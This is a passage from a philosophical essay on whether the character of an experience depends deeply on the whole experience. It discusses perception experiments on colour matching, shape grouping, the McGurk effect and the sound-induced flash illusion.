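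The students reported up, down, left and right more often than slanting directions, much as Palmer had found with stationary triangles. This less prominent result may be the most useful one for the dispute about modes of presentation. It means that a lone triangle still has a frame of reference, which the room or the screen supplies. Dainton's lone triangle and a triangle in a horizontal row may both point rightwards relative to the page, in which case the difference that Chudnoff describes might not exist. *Visual inhomogeneity and reference frames* (García-Pérez, 1989) reports results on triangles that support local frames of reference over global ones, which also makes it less likely that the row as a whole supplies the frame. But evidence about frames isn't yet evidence about character, because the visual system could use one frame or another to work out a direction without the choice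 affecting what the person experiences.

Other measures track appearance more closely. In the first two of the four experiments in *Frames of reference and distinctive figural characteristics affect shape perception* (Davi and Proffitt 1993), people marked the centre of the middle figure in a line of three triangles or three squares. Davi and Proffitt treated a misplaced centre as a sign that the figure looked deformed. In the third, people adjusted the height of triangles in similar lines. Davi and Proffitt concluded that surroundings affect apparent shape as well as apparent direction. This is a small problem for Dainton, because a lone triangle of the same shape might not look like the one in the row even when it seems to point the same way. He could answer by redrawing the lone triangle slightly taller or shorter, as with the Müller-Lyer lines.

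How fast people respond is a poorer guide to the character of their experience. In a 1977 experiment, James Pomerantz and colleagues asked people to find the odd one out among four diagonal lines, one of which leaned the other way. They then added the same L-shaped corner to each line, which turned some of the lines into triangles and the others into arrows. The corners gave no clue on their own, yet people found the odd one much faster. Pomerantz called this the *configural superiority effect*. The effect is good evidence that the visual system responds to whole shapes, but people could have found the odd figure by its overall shape while the diagonal inside it looked just as before. If people had been equally fast with and without the corners, that would not have shown that the diagonals looked the same in both cases either.

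More recent work shows that parts also affect which whole a person sees, which complicates the idea that wholes simply determine how their parts look. In *Multistable grouping beyond the dot lattice*, Van der Hulst, Van Geert and Wagemans (2024) studied how people grouped circles, squares or triangles arranged in regular grids. Most participants grouped small triangles along the directions in which they seemed to point. When the triangles were larger and filled more of the grid, responses shifted towards grouping along their sides. With both sizes, a fairly large group of participants showed neither pattern consistently, so philosophers who describe how "we" see a figure should allow for such differences.

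None of these experiments attempts a transfer, so even a very large change would fit shallow dependence.

### Does failing to imagine something show that it is impossible?

Chudnoff can't imagine the diamond's look elsewhere, so he infers that the look depends on its whole. He argues the same way about the partly hidden disc.

The Müller-Lyer illusion helps test this inference. If you look at the line with outward fins, then close your eyes and imagine a plain line that looks exactly as long, you can probably get close, but you may not know whether the match is exact. You could do much better by drawing the line and adjusting it with a pencil and an eraser. Mental images are too coarse to settle whether two experiences have *exactly* the same character, so a failure to imagine an exact match may show only the limits of mental imagery.

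The failure with the diamond seems different, since a sharper mental image wouldn't help. Imagining a shape that looks like the overlap of two hexagons, with no hexagons to overlap, seems incoherent, like imagining a nephew who has never had an aunt or an uncle. This is better evidence of impossibility than a mere failure to imagine something, because we can see a reason for it. But the reason comes from how we describe the shape. Nobody can be a nephew without an aunt or an uncle, yet a nephew could have had exactly the same face if his parents had been only children. Likewise, "looks like an overlap" may describe how the diamond relates to the hexagons in the experience, rather than what the diamond-presenting part is like in itself.

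This is the crux of the exchange, and imagination can't settle it. A difference inside the diamond's own borders would help the holist. Suppose someone coloured the hexagons to look like two transparent sheets, so that the diamond looked like a double layer. The double look would then seem to belong to the diamond itself, but it might disappear if a screen with a diamond-shaped hole hid the rest of the drawing. An atomist could try to bring it back by other means, such as two faint surfaces at different depths in a stereoscope. Repeated failure would give some support to deep dependence, and much better support than the failure to form a mental image.

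### Meaning and recognition

The duck-rabbit is a drawing of a head with two long projections at one side. A viewer can see the projections as a duck's bill or as a rabbit's ears, and switch between the two while the drawing stays the same. Philosophers disagree about what changes, because they disagree about whether perception has *high-level content*. Some think a visual experience can present something as a bill, a face or a friend. Others think it presents only properties such as shape, colour and position, and that recognition is a further judgement. On the second view, the switch may come from a judgement, or from small changes in attention and in how the lines look.

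Dainton leans towards the second view. He doubts that the visual character of seeing Jim standing next to Mary would have been different if he had also thought "Oh, there's Mary", or had formed no belief at all. Holists might hope that the first view is true, since the projections would then look different as parts of a duck and as parts of a rabbit. But high-level content doesn't by itself make the dependence deep. People can recognise a drawing of a duck's bill with no duck attached, and someone expecting a bill may see the ambiguous lines as one even without the rest of the head. The bill-like look would then depend on memory and expectation, which need not be parts of the experience.

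Chudnoff thinks that understanding can change even the look of some dots. His example is a proof that the first *n* positive whole numbers add up to *n*(*n* + 1)/2:

1. Arrange dots in a triangle, with one dot in the first row, two in the second and so on, down to *n* dots in the last row. The number of dots is the sum of the first *n* numbers.
2. Fit a second triangle of the same size, turned upside down, against the first. Together they form a rectangle of *n* rows with *n* + 1 dots in each, which makes *n*(*n* + 1) dots.
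3. Each triangle contains half of them.

With four rows, for instance, each triangle has 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 dots, and the rectangle has 4 × 5 = 20. Someone who follows the proof sees much the same array of dots as someone who doesn't know the proof. But Chudnoff finds that within the proof the array seems meaningful, open-ended, and part of something larger. He can't imagine a purely sensory experience in which dots seem that way, so he concludes that this character can occur only as part of an intellectual experience, though not necessarily an experience of this proof.

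A critic might say that the person following the proof simply pictures extra rows. Chudnoff suggests starting with an array so large that nobody could picture it growing. That answers the objection about imagery, but not the reply Dainton gives about faces. Following the proof also involves thoughts, including the thought that the pattern would continue in the same way for any number. The sense that the array is open-ended may belong to this thought, while the dots look just as they did before. Chudnoff's report that the *visual* part of the experience feels different is some evidence that it does, but introspection may not reliably show which part of a mixed experience a feeling belongs to. His example better supports the claim that the experience has a character purely sensory experience can't have than the claim that the dots look different.

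Dainton also considers the meanings of words in sentences. "Earthquakes can cause avalanches" and "Avalanches can cause earthquakes" mean different things, but he notices no difference between them in the experienced meaning of *cause*. He also expects none on theoretical grounds. People understand new sentences, such as "Sunspots are caused by the sneezing of whales", because they already know what the words mean. If a word's meaning depended on its sentence, this ability would be very hard to explain. Context does matter for a word like *bank*, but Dainton thinks it usually only selects one of the meanings the word already has.

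Dainton makes one exception, for thoughts about one's own experience. Suppose someone with a toothache thinks "That hurts!" and means the pain. Dainton argues that the thought would not have the experienced content it has if the pain were absent, or if the thinker were referring to a tickle instead. This looks like a clear case of dependence between two parts of a total experience, and it doesn't rely on any drawing. But the dependence runs in only one direction, since the pain would presumably feel much the same if nobody thought about it. Dainton also says that people don't often think about their experiences in this way.

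### Experiences that form no pattern

If at least one of these cases is a real example of deep dependence, then partial holism is true and atomism is false. Complete holism would still need further support, because most of what a person experiences at one time doesn't form a Gestalt. Someone might feel a tingle in one toe, taste cheese, and picture the Eiffel Tower all at once. These experiences don't group together like the six lines, and none of them covers another as the Kanizsa triangle covers the discs.

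According to Dainton, the Gestalt psychologists held that experiences affect one another's character only if they belong to the same sense and to an organised whole. Two things in the same visual field can therefore be independent. Dainton sees no reason to think that the rest of the scene would have looked different if a pile of books at the edge of his view had been a centimetre further to the right.

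Chudnoff, who defends complete holism, agrees that a total experience is not a Gestalt like the three discs, since many of its parts have contents that don't depend on the whole. A random thought, for example, could have the same content whatever else the person was experiencing. He argues instead that the whole affects the *manner* in which a person has each experience, and he bases this argument on the structure of attention rather than on visual figures.

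Many accounts of the unity of consciousness require a single relation that joins everything a subject experiences and also affects what the experience is like. In *Experienced Wholeness*, Wiese (2017) doubts that any plausible account can meet both requirements, and gives up the first. On this view, a person experiences many wholes at once, some of which contain others. Being a whole is also a matter of degree. A flock of birds is an experienced whole, but a weaker one than each bird in it.

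Wiese explains this in terms of regularities that connect what we experience. When a bird flies, its wings and body move together, so knowing where the bird is going helps to predict where each part of it will be. The position of the flock also helps to predict where each bird will be, but less precisely. According to Wiese, the more such a regularity helps to predict, the more strongly the person experiences its elements as a whole. Knowing about the tingle, the cheese or the Eiffel Tower barely helps to predict the other two, so on this view they should form at most a very weak whole. But Wiese allows that something might connect everything, since a person may experience the self, or the world, as a constant presence to which all the rest belongs.

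Wiese calls this a phenomenal holism, but an atomist about character could accept it, because a bird may belong to a strong whole and still look exactly as it would on its own. A partial holist can use the account to decide where to look for deep dependence. If such dependence exists, it is more likely in strong wholes such as a face than among things that merely occur together. To show that it exists, the partial holist would still need a case in which every attempt to reproduce the part's character elsewhere fails.

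## Can a colour seen in context be matched outside it?

Vision scientists have been doing something close to the transfer test on colours for decades. They start from an effect called *simultaneous contrast*, in which a square of grey paper on black card looks lighter than a square of the same paper on white card. This effect alone doesn't show whether the lighter look could also occur on white card.

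Researchers measure such effects with *asymmetric matching*. As Vincent explains in *Fitting psychometric functions to achromatic brightness matching data*, the experimenter fixes the luminance of one patch, the reference, and the participant adjusts a second patch in different surroundings until the two look equally bright. Luminance is roughly how much light a surface sends towards the eye, measured in candelas per square metre.

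Suppose the reference has a luminance of 30 and lies on a dark surround of 10, while the adjustable patch lies on a light surround of 90. At 30, the adjustable patch looks darker than the reference. When the viewer raises it to 45, the two patches look exactly alike. The look of the reference has now occurred on a light surround, so that look doesn't require a dark one. It still depends on the dark surround in the shallow sense, because a patch of 30 looked different on the light surround.

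Even if the two patches matched perfectly, the look might still need some surround, since both patches have one. A perfect match may also be impossible. In the example, the reference is brighter than its surround, while the adjustable patch at 45 is darker than its own. *The peculiar nature of simultaneous colour contrast in uniform surrounds* (Ekroll, Faul and Niederée, 2004) cites work by Whittle and Challands which suggests that two such patches can never match.

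### Greys that refuse to match

In 2006, Alexander Logvinenko and Laurence Maloney argued that people cannot perfectly match grey papers under different lights. Patel (2018), in *Perception of Lighting and Reflectance in Real and Synthetic Stimuli*, explains their argument and tests it. Logvinenko and Maloney had asked people to rate how different pairs of grey surfaces looked. The ratings depended on the papers' *reflectance*, which is the share of the light that a surface reflects, and also on the strength of the light falling on them. Approximately:

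dissimilarity = *a* × (difference in log reflectance) + *b* × (difference in log illumination)

Both differences count as positive, and *a* is larger than *b*. If the lamp over the adjustable paper is four times as strong as the lamp over the reference, the participant can bring the first term to zero by choosing the right paper, but the second term stays at *b* × log 4 whichever paper they choose. On this theory, people in matching experiments choose the least dissimilar paper, which explains why they sometimes complain that none of the papers is right.

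Tokunaga, Logvinenko and Maloney later extended the result to colour. They showed people yellow, blue and neutral papers under lights of 20, 125 or 1,380 lux, and again found that the strength of the light was a separate dimension of difference.

These results support holism less than they seem to. The formula has no term for the neighbouring papers, so it implies that two papers with the same reflectance in the same light will match perfectly, whatever lies next to them. It rules out only a match between a brightly lit paper and a dimly lit one. A holist can reply that a paper looks brightly lit partly because of what surrounds it. This is plausible, since a dark paper in strong light can send the eye as much light as a pale paper in weak light, but the ratings don't establish it.

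Patel also doubts that people can sense only the overall dissimilarity. In her first experiment, six people adjusted both a grey paper and the light on it, which was always two to eight times as strong as the light on a reference paper. She told them to make the two papers look like the same shade of grey under different lights. She scored the results on a scale where 0 means that someone only matched the light reaching the eye, and 1 means that they chose the right paper. If the reference paper reflects 31 per cent of the light and the light on the adjustable paper is four times as strong, scores of 0, 0.8 and 1 would mean choosing papers that reflect about 8, about 23 and exactly 31 per cent.

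The average score was 0.82 with real papers, and 0.94 when six other people did the task with computer-generated images. When Patel asked informally afterwards, participants said that the task was easy and a good match was always possible. *Lightness constancy and illumination discounting* (Logvinenko and Tokunaga, 2011) says that such matches have never been perfect except in scenes with many different reflectances, but "perfect" seems to mean choosing the correct paper. People can choose the wrong paper and still see no difference.

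Patel's result is good evidence that a shade of grey can stay the same when the lighting changes, but weaker evidence that the whole look can. Patel accepts that grey surfaces vary in at least two perceived respects, and suggests that dissatisfied participants have matched the shade but still notice another difference, such as in how brightly lit the patch looks. The atomist needs a match in that respect too.

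In *Maximum likelihood difference scales represent perceptual magnitudes and predict appearance matches*, Wiebel, Aguilar and Maertens (2017) had ten people judge which of two squares on a chequerboard differed more in lightness from a third, with all three in plain view or all three behind the same transparent layer. Scales built from these judgements predicted the matches that people later made between the two settings. This suggests a common scale of lightness, but it also leaves open whether the matches were exact or only the best available, because the scales would predict the same choices either way.

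### When one dial is not enough

*Brightness and Darkness as Perceptual Dimensions* (Vladusich, Lucassen and Cornelissen, 2007) describes a matching failure that does involve the neighbouring colours. Participants saw a grey ring on a screen, with a disc inside it and a background outside. When the disc was black and the background white, the disc made the ring look brighter and the background made it look darker. The paper proposes that a grey has both an amount of brightness and an amount of darkness, so the two effects don't cancel out to leave a single shade of grey.

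In one of their displays, the reference ring had a luminance of 30, between a disc of 10 and a background of 90. Suppose the other ring lies between a disc of 15 and a background of 60. In a simplified version of their model, the first ratio below determines the brightness and the second the darkness.

| Ring | Ring ÷ disc | Background ÷ ring |
|---|---|---|
| Reference, at 30 | 3 | 3 |
| Adjustable, set to 45 | 3 | 1.33 |
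| Adjustable, set to 30 | 2 | 2 |
| Adjustable, set to 20 | 1.33 | 3 |

Raising the adjustable ring's luminance improves the match in brightness but worsens the match in darkness. No setting can fix both, because multiplying the two ratios cancels the ring's luminance and leaves the background's luminance divided by the disc's, which is 9 for the reference and 4 for the other display.

Six people adjusted the ring and then rated, from 1 to 10, how possible a perfect match was. The ratings fell as the two displays differed more in contrast. Low-contrast rings also looked foggy, which might have caused the difficulty, so the researchers ran a second experiment in which both displays had the same overall contrast but the light and dark neighbours could swap places. The ratings again fell short of a perfect match when the neighbours were swapped. The model's predictions fit the general pattern,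 although in one condition it predicted an almost perfect match that people didn't report.

### Missing blues

Ratings of this kind rely on people's judgement of their own matches, but evidence from Ekroll and colleagues relies on it much less. In their first experiment, three people looked at two small squares, each in the middle of a larger square of uniform colour. Everything had the same luminance. The participants adjusted the colour of one small square until it looked as similar as possible to the other.

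Suppose the reference is a pale blue on a grey surround, and the participant has to match it by adjusting a square on a strong blue surround. If the square is slightly less blue than its surround, its colour seems to split into a faint yellow and a separate layer of the surround's blue, so it doesn't look pale blue. If the square is slightly bluer, it looks at least as blue as the surround, which is too blue. Ekroll and colleagues call this the problem of "missing colours". Participants often settled for the blue of the surround, which made the square disappear, and they gave this same setting for several different pale blues.

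Those matches can't all be exact, because two pale blues that each looked exactly like the same third patch would look exactly like each other. In a second experiment, five participants could easily tell apart blues matched to the same patch when both squares were on identical surrounds. The argument is like Stumpf's puzzle about the three greys, except that participants here had only made the patches as similar as they could.

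The second experiment also used surrounds made of many small patches of different colours, with the same average colour as the uniform ones. With these surrounds, the missing colours largely returned. Each reference colour got its own setting, and the settings lay close to a straight line. In a follow-up paper, *Color appearance*, Faul, Ekroll and Wendt (2008) found that the variety of colours in the surround matters less than this result suggests. The similarity between the patch and its surround matters more, and they think the splitting of colour into layers explains most of the effect.

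### What the atomist can say

The experiment shows that a uniform strong blue surround prevents the pale blue look, but this doesn't yet establish deep dependence, because the look might not need a grey surround. Similarly, the cheerful schoolgirl might be unable to stay cheerful at the dentist's even if her cheerfulness doesn't depend on her classmates. Pale blues also occur on the patterned bluish surrounds, although Ekroll and colleagues didn't test whether any of them looks exactly like the pale blue on uniform grey.

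The layered look is a better candidate. Seeing a faint yellow with a blue layer over or behind it seems to require something that marks the blue as a separate layer. Patel gives a similar example, the haze illusion, in which two plus-shaped areas are physically identical, but one looks like an empty hole and the other like a piece of translucent film. Making the hole lighter or darker doesn't make it look like film, because that look depends on the pattern of light and dark where edges cross. The illusion is a real version of the diamond that looks like two transparent sheets. As with the partly hidden disc, though, the wholes in which the layered look could occur may have little in common beyond some sign of a layer.

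An atomist can also say that the match exists outside the range tested. Ekroll's participants couldn't adjust the patch's luminance, and those of Vladusich and colleagues could adjust only luminance. If a look varies in two respects and participants can adjust only one, an atomist should also expect them to fail to match it. There may be other ways to produce the look. Vladusich and colleagues mention that a disc can appear metallic when one eye sees it as darker than its background and the other sees it as brighter, and they suggest that this lustre is brightness and darkness seen together. Someone could try to match the grey ring this way, without putting a black disc inside it and a white background around it. If participants could adjust many such properties and still found no match, the atomist's reply would begin to seem ad hoc.

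Another reply is that participants compare the surroundings as well as the patches. Two patches might look exactly alike, but a participant who senses a difference between their surroundings might attribute it to the patches. This could explain some of the complaints in experiments with different lamps, where the whole scene on one side looks more brightly lit. It can't easily explain the missing blues, because if each pale blue had an exact match on the blue surround, participants should have found a different setting for each one, however much the surrounds distracted them.

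### Brown

Brown is the best everyday candidate for a colour that depends deeply on its surroundings. A dim orange light looks orange in an otherwise dark room, but it can look brown if the area around it becomes much brighter. A brown surface under a strong lamp tends to look orange or yellowish when seen through a black tube that hides everything else. So people seem to see brown only when something brighter is in view.

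Black behaves in a similar way. Bimler, Paramei and Izmailov report in *A whiter shade of pale, a blacker shade of dark* that a brighter neighbour induces blackness in a patch, and that for a grey patch the amount depends on the neighbour's brightness, not its hue. In a later experiment (2008), they asked three people to describe a coloured field of constant luminance while the white ring around it went from far dimmer than the field to twenty times as bright. The participants could use only *red*, *green*, *blue*, *yellow*, *white* and *black*, alone or combined. Their descriptions implied a dimension from blackness to lightness that was separate from hue and saturation. "Brown" wasn't on the list, but if brown is a blackened orange or yellow, induced blackness would explain why it needs a brighter neighbour.

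If an experience can have the character of seeing brown only when it also includes something that looks brighter, atomism is false. But many different wholes would meet this requirement. A table could look exactly the same brown against a white wall, a pale green curtain or the sky, and hearing a bell at the same time would make no difference to the brown.

Perhaps the brighter surround has its effect early in the visual system, before the person experiences anything. In that case, producing the same brain activity by other means could give someone an experience of brown alone, and the dependence on the surround would be merely causal. Being able to picture brown with closed eyes doesn't settle this, because people may be picturing it against something lighter. A better test would use a bright surround that affects the visual system without the person consciously seeing it. If the patch still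 looked brown, experiencing brown would not require experiencing anything brighter. If it always looked orange, the holist would have a much stronger case than the lamp and the tube provide.

### Similarity to colours that nobody is seeing

Colours are also related to colours that are not in view. Orange is more similar to red than to green, and it lies between red and yellow. Structuralists about colour qualities hold that such relations fix what each colour is like, so that being a certain shade of orange just is having a certain place among all possible colours. Psychologists try to map these places. For example, in *Geometrical structure of perceptual color space*, Ennis and Zaidi (2019) had people set the perceived midpoint between two colours to test whether judgements of similarity fit a geometry.

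A structuralist can be an atomist about orange. Structuralism, like holism, makes the character of one colour depend on others, but it concerns all *possible* colours, while holism about character concerns what else the person is experiencing now. A colonel's rank is defined by its place between the ranks above and below, yet a colonel can be alone on an island. Similarly, if someone's whole visual field were orange, that orange would still lie between red and yellow, though the person would be seeing neither. Its place would also stay the same if a bell began to ring.

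Structuralism leads to holism only if the relevant colours are limited to those available in the present surroundings. The missing blues might seem to support this limit, since the range of colours that people can see on a blue surround differs from the range on a grey one. But Ekroll and colleagues report that matches well away from the missing range were satisfying. This suggests that the two sets of colours overlap, rather than each surround having its own set in which no place is the same as any place in another.

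Structuralism threatens one argument for atomism. Atomists can appeal to the common assumption that phenomenal character is intrinsic, which Chuard raised against deep dependence. If structuralism is true, a colour's character is relational, and atomists need another reason to think that it could occur as part of a different whole.

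## Do interactions between the senses support holism?

The colour experiments concern neighbouring experiences within a single sense, but Sprigge's view also requires the buzz we hear to make a difference to the grey of the wall we see. In *Stream of Consciousness*, Dainton held that the senses are almost wholly independent of one another, but he withdrew the claim ten years later in *Phenomenal Holism*. By then, psychologists had described many cases in which what people see changes what they hear, or vice versa. Dainton still denied that these cases support Sprigge's view.

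### A syllable that is not on the soundtrack

McGurk and MacDonald (1976), in *Hearing lips and seeing voices*, showed people a film of a woman whose lips repeatedly formed "ga" while the soundtrack played "ba". Adults reported hearing "da". When the lips formed "ba" and the soundtrack played "ga", most reported a mixture such as "gaba". The same people reported the syllables correctly when they heard the soundtrack alone. MacDonald (2017), in *Hearing Lips and Seeing Voices*, recalls that he and McGurk had made the films for research on infants and at first blamed the technician for bad dubbing, until McGurk listened with his eyes closed and heard the syllable change when he opened them.

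Their explanation was that the sight of the lips fits both "ga" and "da", while the sound of "ba" shares features with "da", so "da" best fits the sight and the sound together.

In the original experiment 98 per cent of adults gave the illusory answer, but later experiments have rarely come close to that. Getz and Toscano (2021), in *Rethinking the McGurk effect as a perceptual illusion*, showed the same films in a laboratory and online, and had people either type their answers or choose from three syllables. The share of "da" answers ranged from 10 to 60 per cent. Among students who typed their answers in the laboratory, 72 per cent of answers were "ba". Getz and Toscano conclude that the effect exists only for some people in some tasks, since the way people answer shouldn't matter so much to a purely perceptual illusion.

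Larger samples confirm that people differ widely in how often they report the McGurk illusion. Magnotti, Basu Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *The McGurk effect is similar in native Mandarin Chinese and American English*, tested 307 people in person with nine films. Mandarin speakers in China reported the illusion on 48 per cent of trials and English speakers in the United States on 44 per cent, but individual rates in both groups ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. Rates also varied by film, from 14 to 83 per cent. *The noisy encoding of disparity model predicts perception of the McGurk effect* reports a similar spread among 80 Japanese speakers, from 0 to 91 per cent, though their average was only 23 per cent.

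### Flashes, palms and displaced voices

Sounds can also change what people see. In *What you see is what you hear* (2000), Shams, Kamitani and Shimojo asked eight people to count the flashes of a white disc on a black screen while they heard one or more beeps. When a single flash came with two beeps, people consistently reported more than one flash, about as many as when the disc flashed twice with one beep or none. The effect began to weaken when beep and flash were 70 milliseconds apart, and people who knew there was only one flash still saw more.

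Shams and colleagues found that one beep did not make several flashes look like one. Keil (2020), in *Double Flash Illusions*, describes later work in which it sometimes does, and other versions that replace the beeps with taps on the skin. In *Grey matter volume in early human visual cortex predicts proneness*, participants saw the extra flash on 62 per cent of trials on average, but individual rates ranged from 2 to 100 per cent. In *Did you see the sound?*, two beeps raised the average number of flashes seen from 0.98 to 1.61 among sighted people, and from 0.55 to 1.03 among people with low vision. The beeps therefore helped people with low vision to see a flash at all, but seldom made them see two.

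In the parchment-skin illusion, which Jousmäki and Hari described in 1998, people rub their palms together while listening to a sound. Changing the level of the sound changes how rough or smooth their palms feel.

In ventriloquism, sight affects where a sound seems to come from, so the performer's voice seems to come from the dummy's moving mouth. With timing, hearing usually has the stronger influence. Bayne, in *The Quilt of Consciousness*, cites experiments in which a sound played just after a flash changes when the flash seems to occur, and others in which a stream of sounds changes how fast a light seems to flicker.

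A common explanation is that the brain gives more weight to the more reliable sense. For the place of a voice, the model is:

perceived place = *w* × (seen place) + (1 − *w*) × (heard place)

Here *w* is the weight of vision, which is larger the less the visual estimates vary compared with the auditory ones. Suppose the voice comes from straight ahead and the dummy's mouth is 10 degrees to the right. If auditory estimates have a standard deviation of 8 degrees and visual ones 2 degrees, the weights of hearing and vision are in the ratio 1/64 to 1/4, so *w* is 16/17. The voice then seems to come from about 9.4 degrees to the right, almost at the dummy's mouth.

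Someone in the dark could hear a voice from that same place if a speaker really stood there, so the apparent place depends on the dummy only in a shallow way. However, the model's combined estimate has a standard deviation of about 1.9 degrees, far less than that of hearing alone. If that precision affects what the experience is like, perhaps no voice in the dark can seem so definitely located. But this would be a limit of human ears, and an animal with better ears might not share it.

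Motion aftereffects also pass between the senses. A person who stares at a waterfall and then looks at the rocks beside it will briefly see them drift upwards. Konkle and colleagues found in 2009 that watching movement in one direction can similarly make people feel movement in the opposite direction on their skin. This is odd evidence for holism about a single moment, because the seen movement is over by the time the felt movement begins. The earlier experience has changed the state of the nervous system, but it is no longer part of the total experience.

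### Why Dainton gave up only half of his view

Dainton denies that such effects support Sprigge because they are contingent, don't affect every part of an experience, are mostly hidden from introspection, and reveal only a shallow dependence.

If one student hears "da" and the next hears "ba" from the same film, the effect of seen lips on heard syllables is contingent, not required by a general truth about experience. Even so, those who hear "da" might be having an experience that nobody could have without seeing a face. Contingency is therefore a good reply to Sprigge, whose claim covers every possible experience, but not to a partial holist.

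Dainton is also right that the effects are selective. A beep has to come within about a tenth of a second of a flash to make it look like more than one, and nothing in these experiments suggests that the beep also changes how the colour of the carpet looks or how an ache in the observer's knee feels.

His appeal to introspection is weaker. People watching the film don't notice that what they see affects what they hear, but McGurk discovered the effect just by closing his eyes. A holist may say that we seldom notice how the parts of an experience depend on each other because we seldom remove one.

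The argument therefore rests mainly on the claim that the dependence is shallow. Dainton says an illusory flash looks like an ordinary flash. If so, the beeps only cause an experience that a second real flash could have produced in silence.

Several findings support him. Shams and colleagues describe the illusory double flash as perceptually equivalent to a real one, and their observers said the same afterwards. In a later experiment, reported in *Sound alters visual evoked potentials in humans*, Shams, Kamitani and colleagues (2001) found that brain responses to illusory flashes were very similar to responses to real ones. In *The Dynamic Double Flash Illusion*, Stiles, Tanguay and Shimojo (2020) report that when a real flash seems to expand, the illusory flash repeats the expansion.

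Other experiments suggest that people can tell illusory flashes from real ones. Most researchers let observers answer only "one" or "two", but *Observers can reliably identify illusory flashes in the illusory flash paradigm* describes an experiment with a third option, for anything that looked different from both one flash and two. Eight novices and six experienced observers each judged 160 real and 160 illusory cases, and could pick out the illusory ones. *Defining Auditory-Visual Objects* also concludes that people perceive illusory flashes differently from real ones, although it accepts that the beeps affect perception and not just people's readiness to answer "two".

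Maynes, Faulkner and colleagues (2023), in *Metacognitive awareness in the sound-induced flash illusion*, asked 46 students to count flashes and rate their confidence from 1 to 4. When students reported two flashes, their average confidence was slightly lower if one was illusory (3.06, for one flash with two beeps) than if both were real (3.22, for two flashes with two beeps). Two real flashes in silence are a more relevant comparison for the dispute about holism, and average confidence there was 3.21. The difference is again small, and people can be less sure of what they saw even if it looked the same.

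The third answer is more of a problem for Dainton, because it shows that an illusory flash doesn't look exactly like the *standard* flash in these experiments. He can reply, as he did about the Müller-Lyer lines, that experimenters should adjust the stimulus, since an illusory second flash might look exactly like a fainter or briefer real one. None of these experiments had observers adjust a silent flash until it matched, so it is possible that no match exists, but nothing about the illusory flash makes that seem likely.

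### Taking "da" away from the lips

The McGurk effect passes the transfer test more easily. In *Are Some of the Basic Units of Consciousness Multimodal?*, Connolly, French and colleagues report that Bayne offered two interpretations of the effect during a discussion at a 2011 conference. On the causal interpretation, seeing the lips makes a person hear "da", but the resulting experience consists of an auditory part and a visual part. On the constitutive interpretation, the result is an audiovisual experience that we can't fully divide into auditory and visual parts.

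Susanna Siegel, supported by Fiona Macpherson, argued for the causal interpretation. People can hear "da" without the film, and see someone mouth "ga" without hearing "da". Each part can occur outside the effect, so the effect doesn't seem to create a new kind of experience.

A holist might object that a recording of "da" has to match the syllable in the film exactly, including its timbre and how clear it sounds. An experiment by Magnotti, Lado and colleagues (2024), in *Repeatedly experiencing the McGurk effect induces long-lasting changes in auditory speech perception*, comes close to providing such a match without changing the sound at all:

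1. Twenty-eight people listened to a man saying "baba", with no picture, and typed what they heard. Nobody typed "dada".
2. On each of the next 14 days, they watched five showings of a film that combined this sound with lips forming "gaga". Half of them usually heard "dada", and the other half usually heard "baba".
3. At least a day after the last film, they listened to the original sound again, without a picture.

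Those who had experienced the illusion now reported "dada" on 37 per cent of these trials, while the others never did. The change was specific to that speaker and syllable. In most people it was weak or faded, but two of the 13 whom the researchers followed up kept hearing "dada" for months without seeing the film again. Two of the researchers had already noticed that, after years of demonstrating the film, they could no longer hear any difference between the sound with the face and without it.

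The experiment also answers part of Getz and Toscano's doubt. If people in the McGurk task were just choosing answers to match the lips, they would have had no reason to type "dada" when no lips were visible. The experiment doesn't quite show a perfect transfer, because people typed syllables and didn't compare the two sounds in every detail. The two researchers did make that comparison, but they knew what they were listening for. A holist could also suggest that listeners were picturing the speaker's face. This seems far-fetched as a general reply, because people hear "da" from strangers on the telephone without picturing anyone's lips.

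The same approach works for another of Bayne's examples, in which two discs move towards each other across a screen and meet. In silence they typically seem to pass through one another, but if there is a sound as they meet, they typically seem to bounce. An animator could make the discs seem to bounce in silence by showing them slowing and rebounding.

### Do the experiences themselves interact?

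This evidence is Fürst's basis for weak phenomenal holism, her claim that the sensory parts of an experience causally affect one another. The claim leaves open whether conscious thoughts have their own character that interacts with the senses.

Fürst uses interaction between the senses to argue against the view that what it is like to think something is entirely a matter of sensory elements, such as inner speech and mental images. If the senses interact, she argues, people whose senses work very differently will have very different overall experiences in the same situation, as when a blind person and a sighted person listen to the same lively debate. Yet both can have the same thought about the debate, so she concludes that the sensory elements can't explain what makes the thought the one it is. This argument requires only causal interdependence between the senses. The McGurk results illustrate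 its starting point, since two people can watch the same film and hear different syllables.

Fürst also says that, as a result, the nature of the sensory parts depends on the whole. Chuard's objection to crediting the whole with a part's influence applies here, since only the sight of the lips seems to change the syllable heard in the McGurk effect.

Even the weak thesis may claim too much, because it is about experiences, while most of the evidence is about what happens in the brain before them. Light from the lips might affect how the auditory system processes the sound, and separately produce an experience of seeing the lips. The seeing and the hearing would then have a common cause, but neither would influence the other. In *The Quilt of Consciousness*, Bayne says that the brain resolves most conflicts between the senses before consciousness, so people never learn of them. Brain recordings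 by Shams and colleagues fit this view, because beeps that produced an illusory flash altered the brain's response to the light very quickly.

Other findings suggest that the visual experience itself may matter. When MacDonald and his colleagues made the picture of the speaker progressively coarser, the illusion became less common but did not disappear until people could no longer recognise a face. Getz and Toscano also mention experiments in which awareness, attention, expectation and mental imagery affected how often people had the illusion. But whatever stops people from recognising a face may also keep the necessary visual signal from reaching the auditory system. To separate the two possibilities, experimenters would have to hide the lips from awareness without weakening the early visual signal, much as with the unseen bright surround for brown.

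If the illusion vanished even then, seeing the lips would probably help cause us to hear "da". That would still not be deep dependence. We can hear an ordinary "da" on the telephone without seeing the speaker's lips, which already counts against deep dependence.

### Flavour

Flavour is harder to divide into the contributions of different senses. *Explaining multisensory experience* points out that a favourite meal loses its appeal when the eater has a bad cold, or when the food is at the wrong temperature or has been through a food processor. Smell, touch and the sense of temperature contribute to flavour, along with taste. Yet the eater seems to have one experience of a flavour rather than several experiences at once.

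If this is right, the flavour of a strawberry has no separate parts for taste and smell, so it has no parts that depend on one another. Several senses together produce a single element, which an atomist can treat like any other. The strawberry could presumably taste the same in the dark as in a sunny garden.

If flavour does have parts, the holist can make a better case. A person eating a strawberry can pick out its sweetness, fruity quality and softness, and the fruity quality may seem to be in the mouth with the sweetness. Sniffing the strawberry doesn't reproduce this, because the smell then seems to come from outside. To test for deep dependence, an experimenter could deliver the aroma through the mouth in plain water and adjust its strength until the fruity quality was as close as possible to the original. If the fruity quality still always seemed to change or to move back into the nose,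 that would be some evidence that it depends deeply on tasting something. Food tastes dull during a cold, but this shows only that reducing smell changes the overall flavour.

### Hearing the kettle that one sees

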